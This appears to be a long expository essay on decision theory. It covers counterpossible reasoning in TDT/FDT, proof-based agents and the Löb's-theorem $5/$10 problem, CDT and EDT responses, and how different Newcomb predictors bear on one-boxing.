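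Ordinary logic has a similar feature, the principle of explosion, by which anything follows from a contradiction. But some counterpossibles seem better than others. Soares and Fallenstein give an example from computer science in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. If P equaled NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve, the encryption that protects the Internet would fail. This claim seems reasonable, and it would still seem so after someone had proved that P does not equal NP.

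### Does FDT need counterpossibles?

Kocurek, a causal decision theorist, offers FDT some help with this. He first argues that most agents don't need counterpossibles. The phrase "the agent's algorithm" is ambiguous in the same way as "the number of planets." The number of planets could have been seven, since the solar system could have formed differently, but the number eight could not have been seven. Likewise, "Andy's procedure" can mean whatever procedure Andy runs. On that reading, "if Andy's procedure returned 'both boxes'" describes something possible, because Andy could have been built to run a different procedure. It becomes a counterpossible only if "Andy's procedure" names one particular mathematical function.

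The papers on FDT use the phrase in the second sense, but Kocurek argues that the first is enough to get the intended answers in Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion. The first sense also suits most people better, because they don't know which function describes their own deliberation. The second sense matters for an agent that is certain which function it runs and would stay certain while supposing that the function's output was different. Kocurek mentions someone who has learned their own algorithm through years of therapy or invasive brain scans, and artificial agents with access to their source code. Andy, who can read his own code at 7:30, could be such an agent.

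The first reading also weakens the argument for joint choice. If Andy had run a different procedure, the experimenter would have copied a different Andy at 7AM, and the simulation would have chosen differently. But this link depends on Andy's state at 7AM, and no longer on the requirement that two runs of one computation agree. A causal theorist can reply that Andy is now asking what kind of agent it would have been best to be, and that CDT already gives the same answer to that question.

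Kocurek's second argument addresses cases where the agent does need counterpossibles. Schwarz had worried that supposing a contradiction would break the rules of probability. An agent that supposes "A and not A" apparently must give both A and its negation a probability of 1, although the two probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek replies that "not" can mean something different in the agent's reasoning than it does in our statement of the rules. The agent can reason with the changed meaning while its probabilities, as we describe them, still obey the rules.

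Kocurek proposes to treat counterpossible reasoning in general as a change in how the agent interprets its words. To evaluate a counterpossible, the agent looks for reinterpretations that make the "if" part true and checks whether the "then" part is true under them. This explains how some counterpossibles can be false, but it doesn't determine which ones. Andy could reinterpret "the output of my procedure" as "both boxes" wherever the procedure runs, which gives TDT's answer, or only in his own case at 8AM, which gives CDT's. Kocurek says that only some reinterpretations are reasonable and that context determines which, so the dispute over step 6 becomes a dispute over which reinterpretations are reasonable here.

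### Choosing with a diagram

Soares and Fallenstein consider two ways to turn counterpossible reasoning into a definite procedure. They test each on two identical deterministic agents that must either cooperate or defect. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

The first method, as in TDT, is surgery on a diagram in which one node represents the algorithm that both agents run. The agent finds that cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1, so it cooperates.

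It is hard to know what else to change when the node changes. Suppose the opponent does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. The calculation is simple once someone has drawn an arrow from the agent's algorithm to the opponent's act and added a random variable. But a different opponent might act on a rough model of the agent without referring to the agent's algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein have no general rule for how setting one algorithm's output should affect the others, so the diagram only records the counterpossibles that its author already accepted.

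### Choosing by proof

The second method has no diagram. The world is a program E(), which contains the agent's program A() and computes an outcome. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome o, it checks every act a for a proof of

A() = a → E() = o

The agent performs the first act for which there is a proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. The arrow is the "if … then" of elementary logic, which is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false.

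With the identical opponent, the agent first looks for an action that gives it 3. Cooperating doesn't, and neither does defecting, because the opponent would defect too. It then looks for an action that gives it 2, finds a proof that cooperating does, and cooperates. The agent doesn't need to be told that the opponent is a copy. Both run A(), so it follows logically that if one cooperates, the other does. The link between their choices is a theorem, which is better support for treating them as one choice than an arrow someone chose to draw in a diagram.

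The method requires an oracle, an imaginary device that can always tell whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein excuse this because they want to define the best choice, not to build a practical agent. The method also needs to prove that an act has a particular outcome, which is a problem when outcomes depend on chance.

The ability to predict others can also hurt such an agent. In a game Soares and Fallenstein take from Vladimir Slepnev, an agent and a human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor, so he writes 9 and expects it to adapt. The agent foresees the 9 and writes 1.

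The arrow also has a more basic problem. Suppose we use the method to find the best act for a program that always returns "Low," where High would yield 3, Med 2 and Low 1. The axioms prove that this program never returns "Med," so "if it returns 'Med,' the outcome is 3" is true because its "if" part is false. If the search checks Med before High, it recommends Med.

This problem doesn't arise when the procedure evaluates itself. Suppose the axioms proved that it won't perform some act. They would then also prove that the act leads to the best outcome, and the search would find that proof in its first round. The procedure would then perform either that act, contradicting the axioms, or another act that provably leads to the best outcome. So either the procedure gets the best outcome, or the axioms don't prove that it won't perform any particular act. This result depends on the search starting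 with the best outcome.

### The $5 bill and the $10 bill

An agent that searches in a different way can fail at a very easy problem. The post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that misleading proofs could cause this kind of failure.

In Demski and Garrabrant's version, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants only money. It knows its own source code and that of its world, which pays 5 if it takes the $5 and 10 if it takes the $10. It spends a long time trying to prove a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y." If it finds a proof of one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect it to find no such proof and take the $10.

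In fact the agent takes the $5 if it searches for long enough, because of Löb's theorem. Löb showed that a system of axioms can prove "if P has a proof in the system, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. In symbols, with □P for "P is provable,"

□(□P → P) → □P

Now let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets 5, and if it takes the $10, it gets 0."

1. Suppose P has a proof.
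2. The agent, searching for long enough, will find a proof in which the $5 pays more.
3. It will then take the $5.
4. The world will pay 5, so the first half of P is true.
5. The agent won't take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
6. So if P has a proof, P is true. The axioms are strong enough to prove this, because steps 1 to 5 use only the source code of the agent and its world.
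7. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
8. The agent finds a suitable proof and takes the $5.

Every step of this reasoning is valid, even though it looks circular. The agent has proved that it gets nothing if it takes the $10, and this is true only because it doesn't take the $10. Thinking for longer won't help, and neither will experience, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees what would happen. Yudkowsky had suggested trying the other option once out of curiosity, but this agent has no reason to.

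Demski and Garrabrant admit that the example is slightly unfair, because the agent takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 by default. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, studies an agent that finds a payoff for each act and takes the act with the higher one. This agent makes the same mistake if it knows the order in which it searches for proofs. It reasons that if it could prove it would take the $5, it could also prove that the $10 pays nothing, and would find that proof first. It would then take the $5, and by Löb's theorem it does. This argument depends on the search order. If it worked for any search order, the agent could prove in the same way that it takes the $10, which would be a contradiction.

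Benson-Tilsen shows that such an agent, choosing between the $5 and $10 bills, takes the $5 if the first payoff it tests for the $10 is lower than both 5 and the first payoff it tests for the $5. This happens, for example, if it first tests whether the $10 pays 0 and whether the $5 pays 5.

### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov found a repair, known as "playing chicken with the universe," which Slepnev reported in 2011. Before the agent looks for any payoffs, it checks whether it can prove that it won't perform some act. If it finds such a proof, it performs that act immediately.

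If the agent proved that it won't take the $10, it would carry out its threat and take the $10, making the conclusion of the proof false. As long as the axioms prove only truths, no such proof exists, and the agent never has to carry out the threat. It therefore can't prove that the $10 pays nothing by first proving that it won't take the $10. It finds the true payoffs and takes the larger bill.

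Starting with the best outcome protects an agent in the same way. If the agent first tests whether each act yields the highest possible payoff, a proof that it won't perform an act would make that act appear to yield that payoff. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for the class of agents he studies, which know their search order, only this kind of search guarantees the best act in every case.

The repair shows how far an agent's ignorance of its own choice can support Yudkowsky's defense. The agent with the two bills also started out not knowing what it would do, but it worked that out by reasoning, which an agent that plays chicken can't do. In a simple deterministic world, this lasting ignorance is enough for an agent with a proof oracle to find the true payoff of every option.

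The drawback is that the agent deliberately prevents itself from knowing what it will do. Benson-Tilsen calls the strategy unappealing and says an agent able to edit its own code might delete the check. The repair also doesn't carry over easily to agents that use probabilities. The obvious equivalent is to perform any act with probability zero, but in the system he considers for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this may only make the act's probability infinitesimal. The agent would then still be conditioning on something it is practically sure won't happen.

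The post *two issues with playing chicken with the universe* objects that the agent might instead prove things correlated with its act. For instance, it might study its own brain scans and the workings of a predictor, and derive a contradiction from assuming that it takes the $10. This objection is weak against an agent with an oracle, because that contradiction proves the agent won't take the $10, and the check would find the proof. The objection is stronger against an agent with limited time, which might find the misleading payoff without completing the check.

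Benson-Tilsen mentions a simpler method: the agent could replace itself in the description of the world with a program that just takes the $10, then calculate the payoff. This gives the right answer for the two bills. But he wants to understand agents that can use logic to recognize their own copies, and an agent that only replaces itself in one marked place would miss copies elsewhere.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* diagnoses a related case, in which a proof supposes that the agent performed some act and infers that the agent's proof search must have succeeded. The inference is valid, but it goes backward from an effect to its cause, like avoiding gum because abstaining is a sign of good genes. In a causal diagram, surgery blocks such inferences by cutting the arrows that lead into the act, but a proof search has no arrows to cut.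 It can find the connections between instances without help, but it doesn't distinguish what results from an act from what the act is merely a sign of. A causal diagram makes that distinction, but somebody has to put in the connections by hand.

### The same trouble for causal decision theory

If the laws of nature are deterministic, CDT also has to evaluate acts that can't happen. The past and the laws together allow an agent only one act, and under CDT the agent holds both fixed because it can't influence either.

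Kment discusses a bet devised by Arif Ahmed that makes this expensive. An agent is certain that determinism is true, and must either raise its arm or keep it down:

| | The past and the laws rule out raising the arm | They don't |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | +$10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | +$1 | −$10 |

If the agent raises its arm, then the past and the laws didn't rule this out, and it loses $1. If it keeps its arm down, then they did rule out raising it, and the agent gains $1. But the agent can't affect whether they ruled it out. Let p be its probability that they did. CDT values raising the arm at 11p − 1 and keeping it down at 11p − 10. Raising the arm has the higher value whatever p is, so CDT recommends it, although an agent that does so is certain to lose $1.

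Elga (2021) proves a more general result in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, using two bets. The first bet concerns D, the statement that certain deterministic laws are true, which the agent thinks is more likely than not. The agent wins a prize if it raises its hand and D is true, or if it keeps its hand down and D is false. It seems obvious that the agent should raise its hand. The second bet concerns H, the statement that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with those laws, entails that the agent raises its hand now. The agent gets a large prize if H is true and a small one for keeping its hand down. It can't affect H, so anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem should keep their hand down.

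Suppose a theory values each act by the agent's probabilities on the supposition that it performs the act, as EDT and the main versions of CDT do. Elga writes these probabilities as follows:

| Supposition | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand up | a | b | 0 | c |
| Hand down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros appear because H and D together entail a raised hand, while D without H rules one out. The agent raises its hand in the first bet only if a is greater than d + f. It keeps its hand down in the second bet, however small the small prize is, only if a + b is no greater than d. But a can't be both greater than d and no greater than d, so no theory of this form can give both answers.

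Elga wishes he didn't have to choose between the solutions. Accepting EDT means giving up the second answer. Some philosophers say these aren't real decisions, and others would let an agent's act make a difference to the laws or the past. Some causal theorists are considering another proposal, which is to allow impossible worlds into the theory of conditionals. FDT needs the same kind of remedy.

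In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) replies that Elga's proof uses the same probabilities for both bets. An agent may start with the same probabilities but change them as it deliberates, because the prizes affect what it expects to do. Fusco illustrates this with someone in Hoboken, New Jersey, who is 75% confident that she will stay there. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it predicted she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it predicted she would go there. At first, staying has an expected value of $7.50 and going has one of $3.75. As she becomes more confident that she will stay, she also becomes more confident that the money is in Hoboken.

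In a second problem, the predictor has put $20 in her bank account if it forecast that she would stay, and another $5 is waiting in Secaucus whatever it forecast. Going is now better by $5 however likely she thinks each forecast is, so she goes, and becomes confident that the predictor expected this. She started with the same probabilities in both problems and ended with different ones. According to Fusco, an agent can likewise raise its hand in Elga's first bet and keep it down in the second. If it faces both bets at once, the combined prizes create a new problem in which keeping the hand down may no longer dominate.

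Fusco's reply is a good answer to Elga's proof, but it doesn't help with Ahmed's bet, where CDT rates raising the arm $9 better whatever the agent expects to do. It also relies on an idea much like Yudkowsky's, that even if one option is objectively impossible, the agent can choose which option it justifiably believes is impossible. James Joyce, another defender of CDT, thinks that if the laws in such a bet are true, the agent doesn't really face a decision, because one option is impossible even though the agent doesn't know which. He thinks the agent should consider only the cases in which those laws are false.

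Kment combines EDT and CDT. An agent should evaluate its options with EDT on the assumption that facts outside its influence determine its act, and with CDT on the assumption that they don't, then weight the two results by how likely it thinks each assumption is. An agent that follows this rule keeps its arm down in Ahmed's bet. The rule also implies that Andy should take one box if he is certain that his state at 7AM and his surroundings determine his choice. This argument for taking one box doesn't rely on joint choice or counterpossibles.

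So TDT isn't the only theory that has to evaluate acts that can't happen. The problem of the two bills isn't specific to TDT either, since it involves no predictor or copies and can affect any agent that acts on what it proves about itself. But a causal theorist has an easier task in one respect. Even if the past and the laws rule out raising an arm, the arm goes up in some possible worlds where the past was slightly different or a small miracle broke the laws. Lewis's account uses such a miracle just before the act, and the causal theorist can then use ordinary theories of conditionals to work out what follows. But a fixed computation has the same result in every possible world. A timeless agent therefore has to go beyond those theories, and it also has to work out which other computations would change along with its own.

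## When does a prediction depend on the same procedure as the choice?

The experimenter runs an exact copy of Andy, so it is easy to see which other computation would change along with his own. Most forecasters don't run a copy. A Predictor might rely on an interview, a personality test or records of what similar people have done. Joint choice gives the agent no reason to take one box unless the forecast depends on the agent's own procedure, so a timeless agent needs to know how the Predictor works as well as how often it is right.

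### How much dependence is enough

Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability g that the forecast would match whatever its procedure returned. Otherwise the forecast has nothing to do with the procedure, and the opaque box is full with some probability q either way. The two options are then worth:

One box: g × 1,000,000 + (1 − g) × q × 1,000,000

Both boxes: 1,000 + (1 − g) × q × 1,000,000

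The terms containing q cancel, so taking one box is better by

g × 1,000,000 − 1,000

The expected gain from taking one box instead of both is positive when g, the probability that the forecast depends on the agent's procedure, is above 0.001. An agent that puts this probability at 0.01 gains $9,000 on average by taking one box.

A Predictor may also run the procedure but sometimes make mistakes. Then g is the chance of a full box if the procedure returns "one box," minus the chance if it returns "both boxes." For a Predictor that is right 99% of the time, g is 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98.

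Accuracy alone doesn't determine g. Suppose the Predictor tosses a fair coin whenever its forecast doesn't depend on the agent. It is then right with probability g + (1 − g)/2, so g = 0.001 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.5005, the same threshold as under EDT. But a forecast can also match the choice because of a shared upbringing or some other common cause. R might then be 0.9 while g is zero, and EDT would recommend taking one box while TDT would recommend taking both.

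### Changing the agent's decision theory

Sjölander gets the same number from an ordinary causal model that contains no abstract computations. One variable, the decision theory that the agent follows, influences the agent's beliefs about the problem and the agent's act. Other traits, such as age, sex and education, influence the decision theory, the beliefs, the act and the forecast. The most important arrow runs from the decision theory to the forecast. Sjölander includes it because the Predictor may be able to observe things that a person's decision theory affects, such as eye movements, body language or brain activity.

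He then imagines a policymaker who could get everyone to follow a single theory, for example through education, and asks which theory would give the highest average payoff. Write x for the small sum and z for the large one. Let c be the probability that the Predictor forecasts two-boxing if everyone follows CDT, and e the probability if everyone follows EDT. The averages are:

Everyone follows CDT: x + z × (1 − c)

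Everyone follows EDT: z × (1 − e)

CDT does better exactly when c − e is smaller than x/z, which is 0.001 for the usual sums. If the theory completely determines the forecast, c − e is 1 and EDT does better by $999,000. If the theory has no effect on the forecast, CDT does better by $1,000.

The result assumes that agents have correct beliefs about the quantities their theory tells them to use, and that the Predictor is accurate enough for EDT agents to take one box. Sjölander also assumes that if two theories lead everyone to the same act, the Predictor is equally likely to forecast two-boxing under each. EDT therefore represents any theory that has everyone take one box, which would include TDT if its followers took one box.

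The difference c − e plays the same role as g, but it measures the causal effect of changing someone's theory before the Predictor examines them. A causal decision theorist can accept the whole calculation and still take both boxes once the boxes are ready. The model does show that this kind of dependence needn't be mysterious, since a researcher who could retrain participants could measure it, at least in principle.

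### A Predictor that works from statistics

Neal describes a Predictor that a rich and unscrupulous person could build today. It sorts people into categories using ordinary facts such as birthplace, height, brain size and whether they have taken a philosophy course. It then predicts each person's choice from the share of people in their category who take one box.

If the Predictor forecasts the more common choice in each group of people, it will usually be more accurate for one-boxers than for two-boxers, or the reverse. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. With this method, the Predictor is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. It can equalize these figures by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger one, which makes it right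 77% of the time for both.

People may not do what they say they would do in an imaginary case, so to collect the data, the Predictor has to stage the problem for test subjects and give them false evidence of its accuracy. It then adjusts the advertised accuracy and tries again until it can achieve the accuracy it advertises.

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky did something similar in 1992. They told 40 people that a program had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions, and 65% took one box. The program didn't exist, but Shafir and Tversky found afterward that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have been right about 70% of the time with one-boxers and 71% with two-boxers. Neal thinks these figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the rule using the same 40 people. Even so, an accuracy well above 0.5005 seems achievable.

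It is harder to keep participants from knowing too much. Neal discusses a story in which a forecaster asks a philosophy student only whether she is one. She knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. This is no longer Newcomb's problem, because she learns nothing more about the box from her own choice. It would still be Newcomb's problem if she didn't know her category, or if she knew it but had no idea how people in it tend to choose. In the second case, the accuracy she should expect may change a little. Suppose the Predictor is right 70% of the time overall and uses two categories, and she knows that hers contains a fifth of the population. With no other information, she should think the forecast has about a 63% chance of being right.

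### One forecast for everyone

Neal argues that an agent should take both boxes when it faces this statistical Predictor. He bases his argument on a simpler, "impersonal" problem in which the Predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. It estimates what share of a population would take one box. If the share is more than half, it fills the opaque box for every participant. Otherwise, it leaves them all empty. Participants know only that the share is either R or 1 − R.

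Suppose R is 0.8. An agent who considers itself typical, and who begins by thinking both shares equally likely, takes one box. The probability that the share is 80%, and so that the box is full, is now

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same calculation, an agent who takes both boxes should be 80% confident that the opaque box is empty. EDT therefore recommends taking one box, as it does in the standard problem. But everyone in the population finds the same thing in the opaque box, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. One-boxers expect the opaque box to be full only because each of them treats their own choice as evidence of the majority's choice.

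Neal imagines the population as the adults of Toronto. One Torontonian's choice might resemble the majority's because of the climate, shared genes or a book that many people in the city have read. Neal argues that the agent doesn't need to know which explanation is right. If the agent knew the exact causes, taking both boxes would clearly be right, just as smoking is right in the smoking lesion problem. Since this is true for every possible set of causes, taking both boxes is also right for someone who doesn't know them. Neal applies the same reasoning to the Predictor that uses categories. The causes are more complicated in that case, and he suspects that this leads people into what Shafir and Tversky call "quasi-magical thinking."

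Ahmed, who defends EDT, denies that the right choice when the causes are known must also be right when they are unknown. Before the agent learns the causes, its act is evidence about what is in the box, and afterward it isn't, so he regards these as different problems. Neal replies with a version of the smoking lesion problem in which the lesion works through the smoker's decision rule and the smoker can pay a small sum to find out whether they have it. EDT seems to recommend paying for the test and then smoking whatever the result. Neal finds this irrational, since the smoker could smoke without paying.

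A timeless agent can agree with Neal here, because Toronto would have the same climate and bookshops even if the agent's procedure returned a different output. But his argument doesn't apply to a Predictor that runs the agent's procedure, because a TDT agent can't treat the forecast as fixed while it considers different outputs.

### Simulating the agent

Neal thinks a Predictor could be 99.99% accurate only by simulating the agent's thoughts in detail. Someone's choice might depend on whether a certain memory comes to mind, or on whether their pencil breaks during a calculation, and no set of categories will capture that. The Predictor would have to measure the person's brain and simulate the room as well. This is far beyond current technology, and quantum physics rules out a perfect copy. A program on an ordinary digital computer would be easy to copy exactly, but Neal regards that as a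 separate problem.

If the Predictor does simulate the agent, Neal recommends taking one box, because the agent may be the simulation. Under EDT, the advantage of one-boxing is 999,000 × R. For a very accurate Predictor, this is about twice the $499,500 that causal reasoning gives, because the EDT figure also includes the benefit that arises because the other instance will probably make the same choice.

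Neal's recommendation depends on the simulation being conscious. If it weren't, he says, the agent would know they weren't the simulation and should treat the forecast like one based on categories, so Neal would take both boxes. Consciousness makes no difference under TDT. A machine that works out Andy's choice without having any experiences still returns whatever Andy's procedure returns, so TDT recommends taking one box.

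Neal also considers a Predictor that runs three simulations and follows the majority, with each instance making its own random draw. Let t be the probability of taking both boxes. At least two of the three simulations do so with probability 3t² − 2t³, so the average payoff is

1,000t + 1,000,000 × (1 − 3t² + 2t³)

This is highest when t is about 1 in 6,000, and it exceeds the payoff from certain one-boxing by about eight cents. The gain is tiny, but it exists because one stray simulation doesn't change the majority. Sjölander states a more general condition for randomizing. At the best value of t, a small increase in t raises the probability that the Predictor forecasts two-boxing by x/z times as much. (The condition can also pick out the worst value, as it does here when t is close to 1.)

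Neal concludes that we shouldn't think of the real and simulated participants as one person who must always make the same choice. He is right that their acts can differ, but joint choice doesn't require identical acts. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, points out that a decision procedure may output a randomized act. All four participants can therefore share the output "take both boxes with probability t" and still act differently, as the absent-minded driver can at his two exits.

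### Prediction by nationality

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that a Predictor can predict well without running anything like the agent's procedure. For example, Scots might tend to take one box and the English both, and the Predictor might know only where the agent comes from. Or it may have painted the transparent box green, the agent's favorite color, so that the agent will struggle to leave it behind. He concludes that FDT would recommend taking both boxes in the vast majority of Newcomb problems, even though the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to be a reason to adopt the theory.

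Several commenters reply that taking both boxes is right in these cases. An English agent who takes only the opaque box is still English, so the box is empty and the agent has given up $1,000. An agent following EDT would also take both boxes if it knew that it was English and that the Predictor always leaves the opaque box empty for English people.

This is convincing as advice, but it weakens Yudkowsky's complaint that Bob treats himself as an exception. A timeless agent also treats itself as an exception when the Predictor uses nationality. If the agent doesn't know another player's nationality, it will infer from that player's choice what is probably in the box, but it won't choose its own act on that basis. So treating oneself differently from other players can't always be a mistake, and the case for one-boxing has to rest on the shared computation. MacAskill says the attraction of one-boxing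 never seemed to depend on how the Predictor worked. Anyone who feels that way has more reason to adopt EDT than TDT.

Demski suggests that even a forecast based on nationality may depend to some degree on the agent's procedure. Suppose the agent is Scottish and takes both boxes partly because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. If the agent's reasoning had led to taking one box instead, the reasoning of the other Scots who read it might have too. Demski adds that a change among 10% of Scots might not alter the forecast.

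It might still be enough to change the agent's choice. Suppose the Predictor fills the box for Scots if more than half of them take one box, and the agent thinks the one-boxers among the other 90% are equally likely to make up any share of all Scots from 0% to 90%. The readers of the fairy tale decide the majority if that share is between 40% and 50%, which has a probability of one in nine. So g is about 0.11, and taking one box gains about $110,000 on average. Because the threshold is only 0.001, a timeless agent should take both boxes only if it is almost certain that people who share its reasoning can't change the forecast.

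TDT and Neal therefore disagree about some statistical Predictors as well as some simulations:

| How the Predictor makes its forecast | Neal | TDT |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a conscious simulation of the agent | One box | One box |
| Computes the agent's choice without creating a conscious being | Both boxes | One box |
| Uses data on a group or population in which nobody shares the agent's procedure | Both boxes | Both boxes |
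| Uses data on a group or population in which some people share it | Both boxes | One box if they have more than a 0.1% chance of changing the forecast |

It is hard to decide who shares the agent's procedure. No two people have identical brains or memories, so on a strict reading nobody else in Scotland runs it, and TDT recommends taking both boxes. On a looser reading, thousands of people might run the same procedure.

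### Small changes in the Predictor

MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice would change too abruptly. Suppose a physical condition, like the lesion, inclines people to take one box and also causes money to be in the opaque box. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. If the money is there instead because somebody looks for the condition, infers that the agent will take one box, and fills the opaque box, MacAskill expects that FDT would recommend taking one box. He thinks it arbitrary that the condition's influence should matter more because it passes through another agent. Between these two cases there could be a long series in which the observer understands a little more each time, and at some point a tiny change would reverse the advice.

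A commenter who works at MIRI doubts that FDT would change its advice in the first example. The observer reads only the condition, which comes before the agent's reasoning and would be the same whatever the agent concluded. On this view, FDT recommends taking both boxes with or without the observer, and the prediction depends on the agent's reasoning only if the observer works out what the agent will conclude.

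That reply addresses the example but not the series. The commenter also replies that good advice often changes abruptly. For example, a traveler who chooses the cheaper of two hotels will switch when its price rises slightly above the other's. Demski adds that CDT's advice can reverse after a small change in a problem's causal structure.

The comparison with hotels works if g rises gradually. The advice then reverses at g = 0.001, where the two options are worth the same, so an agent that gets g slightly wrong loses almost nothing. But if a Predictor either runs the agent's procedure or doesn't, a tiny physical change could take g from 0 to 1. The value of taking one box instead of two would then jump from −$1,000 to $999,000, so the comparison fails. An agent who is unsure how the Predictor works can average over the possibilities, and its estimate of g may then change smoothly. But this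 assumes there is a fact about whether the Predictor runs the agent's procedure, and MacAskill doubts that there is.

### Which function does a machine compute?

MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with one from a foreign country that shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. If the sign means the same thing there as here, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then returns its negative. If people there use the sign the other way around, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. Nothing inside the machines determines which description is correct. MacAskill argues that we could likewise describe a Predictor's machine as running Andy's procedure or a different one, and that FDT therefore makes no definite recommendation.

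A commenter answers that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a fixed translation turns one's results into the other's. If Andy's simulation spoke French, he could still compare the case where he says "one box" and it says "une boîte" with the case where he says "two boxes" and it says "deux boîtes". As long as the experimenter responds to "une boîte" by filling the box, Andy's options have the same payoffs as before. This seems to me a sufficient answer to the problem of the minus sign.

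MacAskill raises a harder version of this problem. Most accounts of physical computation hold that a system computes something if its physical states map onto the steps of the computation. If we can choose the mapping freely enough, many systems compute many things, and some part of the US economy might happen to match Andy's procedure. To imagine the procedure giving a different output, Andy would then have to imagine a different economy, and the effects of that change could outweigh anything in the boxes.

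Demski agrees that a good account must avoid this result and that avoiding it is one of the main obstacles to finding one, but thinks we need such an account anyway, because whether an organism is suffering plausibly depends on what computations take place in it. Neal relies on a similar view when he assumes that a detailed simulation of a person would be conscious, so his argument for one-boxing has the same gap.

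One way to exclude the economy is to choose the translation first and then vary the input. Two calculators that agree on 678 × 987 should also agree on 679 × 987 under the same translation, and a simulation of Andy should answer many other questions as he would. An accidental match would almost certainly fail this test. The test doesn't require counterpossibles, because it involves only situations that could really occur. It also allows for degrees, since a rough model might agree with Andy on 90% of questions. But someone still has to decide which questions count, and a model could reach 90% by recording Andy's habits without following his reasoning. Such a model would be much like the Predictor that uses categories.

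### Does the function explain the behavior?

Some critics of FDT think it gets the order of explanation wrong. An engineer who designs a calculator starts with arithmetic and builds a machine to follow it. But the human brain evolved, and we can tell which function it computes only by looking at what it does and what it would do with other inputs. These critics argue that the brain's behavior determines which function it computes, so it is a mistake to suppose a different output for the function and ask how the behavior would change.

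Defenders reply that a person and an accurate simulation are connected only in the way two calculators working on the same problem are. They don't think of functions as acting on brains.

This explains why the two choices match, which a causal theorist already accepts, but it doesn't help with step 6 of the argument for one-boxing. Suppose Andy takes one box and considers what would have happened if he had taken both. If a function is only a summary of behavior, then perhaps a different function would have described Andy, while the simulation would have done what it did. The two would no longer have been instances of one procedure, and Andy would have gained $1,000. To get TDT's answer, he needs a reason to think that if he had taken both boxes, the simulation would have too. The fact that the experimenter copied him isn't enough, because, as with Kocurek's first reading, that connection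 runs through Andy's earlier state, which a causal theorist holds fixed.

Demski argues that CDT has a related problem, since it also takes a diagram as given without explaining how the agent learned it. In Demski's example, a robot repeatedly plays a game against an exact simulation of itself, and whenever the robot makes a different move, so does the simulation. Demski suggests that the robot would more easily infer that it controls the simulation than that the two run on separate computers and are causally independent. Ordinary methods for discovering causes might therefore lead it to draw something like TDT's diagram, though Demski admits that this could be an accident of the methods rather than a proper foundation for the theory.

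A causal theorist would tell the robot to run a better experiment by tossing a coin to choose its moves. If the simulation tossed its own independent coin, their moves would no longer reliably match, and the robot would conclude that it doesn't control the simulation. But both would still have decided to toss a coin. The experiment tests whether one move affects the other, which isn't part of TDT.

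## Does doing better on such problems show that the choice is rational?

Yudkowsky's case for joint choice rests partly on how the forecast and the choice depend on one computation, and partly on results. One-boxers usually leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand, so one-boxers like to ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" The 2010 paper develops this taunt into something close to a proof by describing an agent that no other agent can outperform on a large class of problems, including Newcomb's.

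### Fair and unfair problems

An agent's earnings are evidence about its reasoning only if the problem doesn't favor agents of its kind. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a superintelligence that can read thoughts offers a parent $1,000 in box A or $2,000 in box B. It will kill the parent's daughter unless the parent picks a box by alphabetical order. Taking box A to save her isn't enough, because the parent must actually use the alphabetical rule. People who choose alphabetically do better here, but that doesn't show that choosing alphabetically is a good way to make decisions.

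Yudkowsky excludes such cases by looking at the steps by which a problem assigns a payoff to each agent. In an *action-determined* problem, the only facts about the agent that these steps use are the acts it has already performed. In a *decision-determined* problem, they may also use the agent's "decision-type", meaning what it decides when it faces the choice, even if it hasn't faced it yet. The steps can't use the agent's genes, name or way of reasoning in either kind of problem.

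Newcomb's problem uses the decision-type twice, once when the Predictor fills the box and once when the agent chooses. It is therefore decision-determined, but it isn't action-determined, because the Predictor responds to a choice the agent has yet to make. The gum problem is neither, since its payoffs depend on a gene. Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem isn't decision-determined either, because in a footnote he has the Predictor leave the box empty for anyone it expects to choose by tossing a coin, which penalizes a method of choosing.

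A problem isn't decision-determined just because everyone who made the same choice got the same result. Suppose a vaccine makes people with one genotype sick for a month and people with another sick for a day, but only people with the first genotype have ever taken it. Judging by the record, the vaccine always causes a month of illness, but someone with the second genotype who knew the facts would be foolish to rely on that record.

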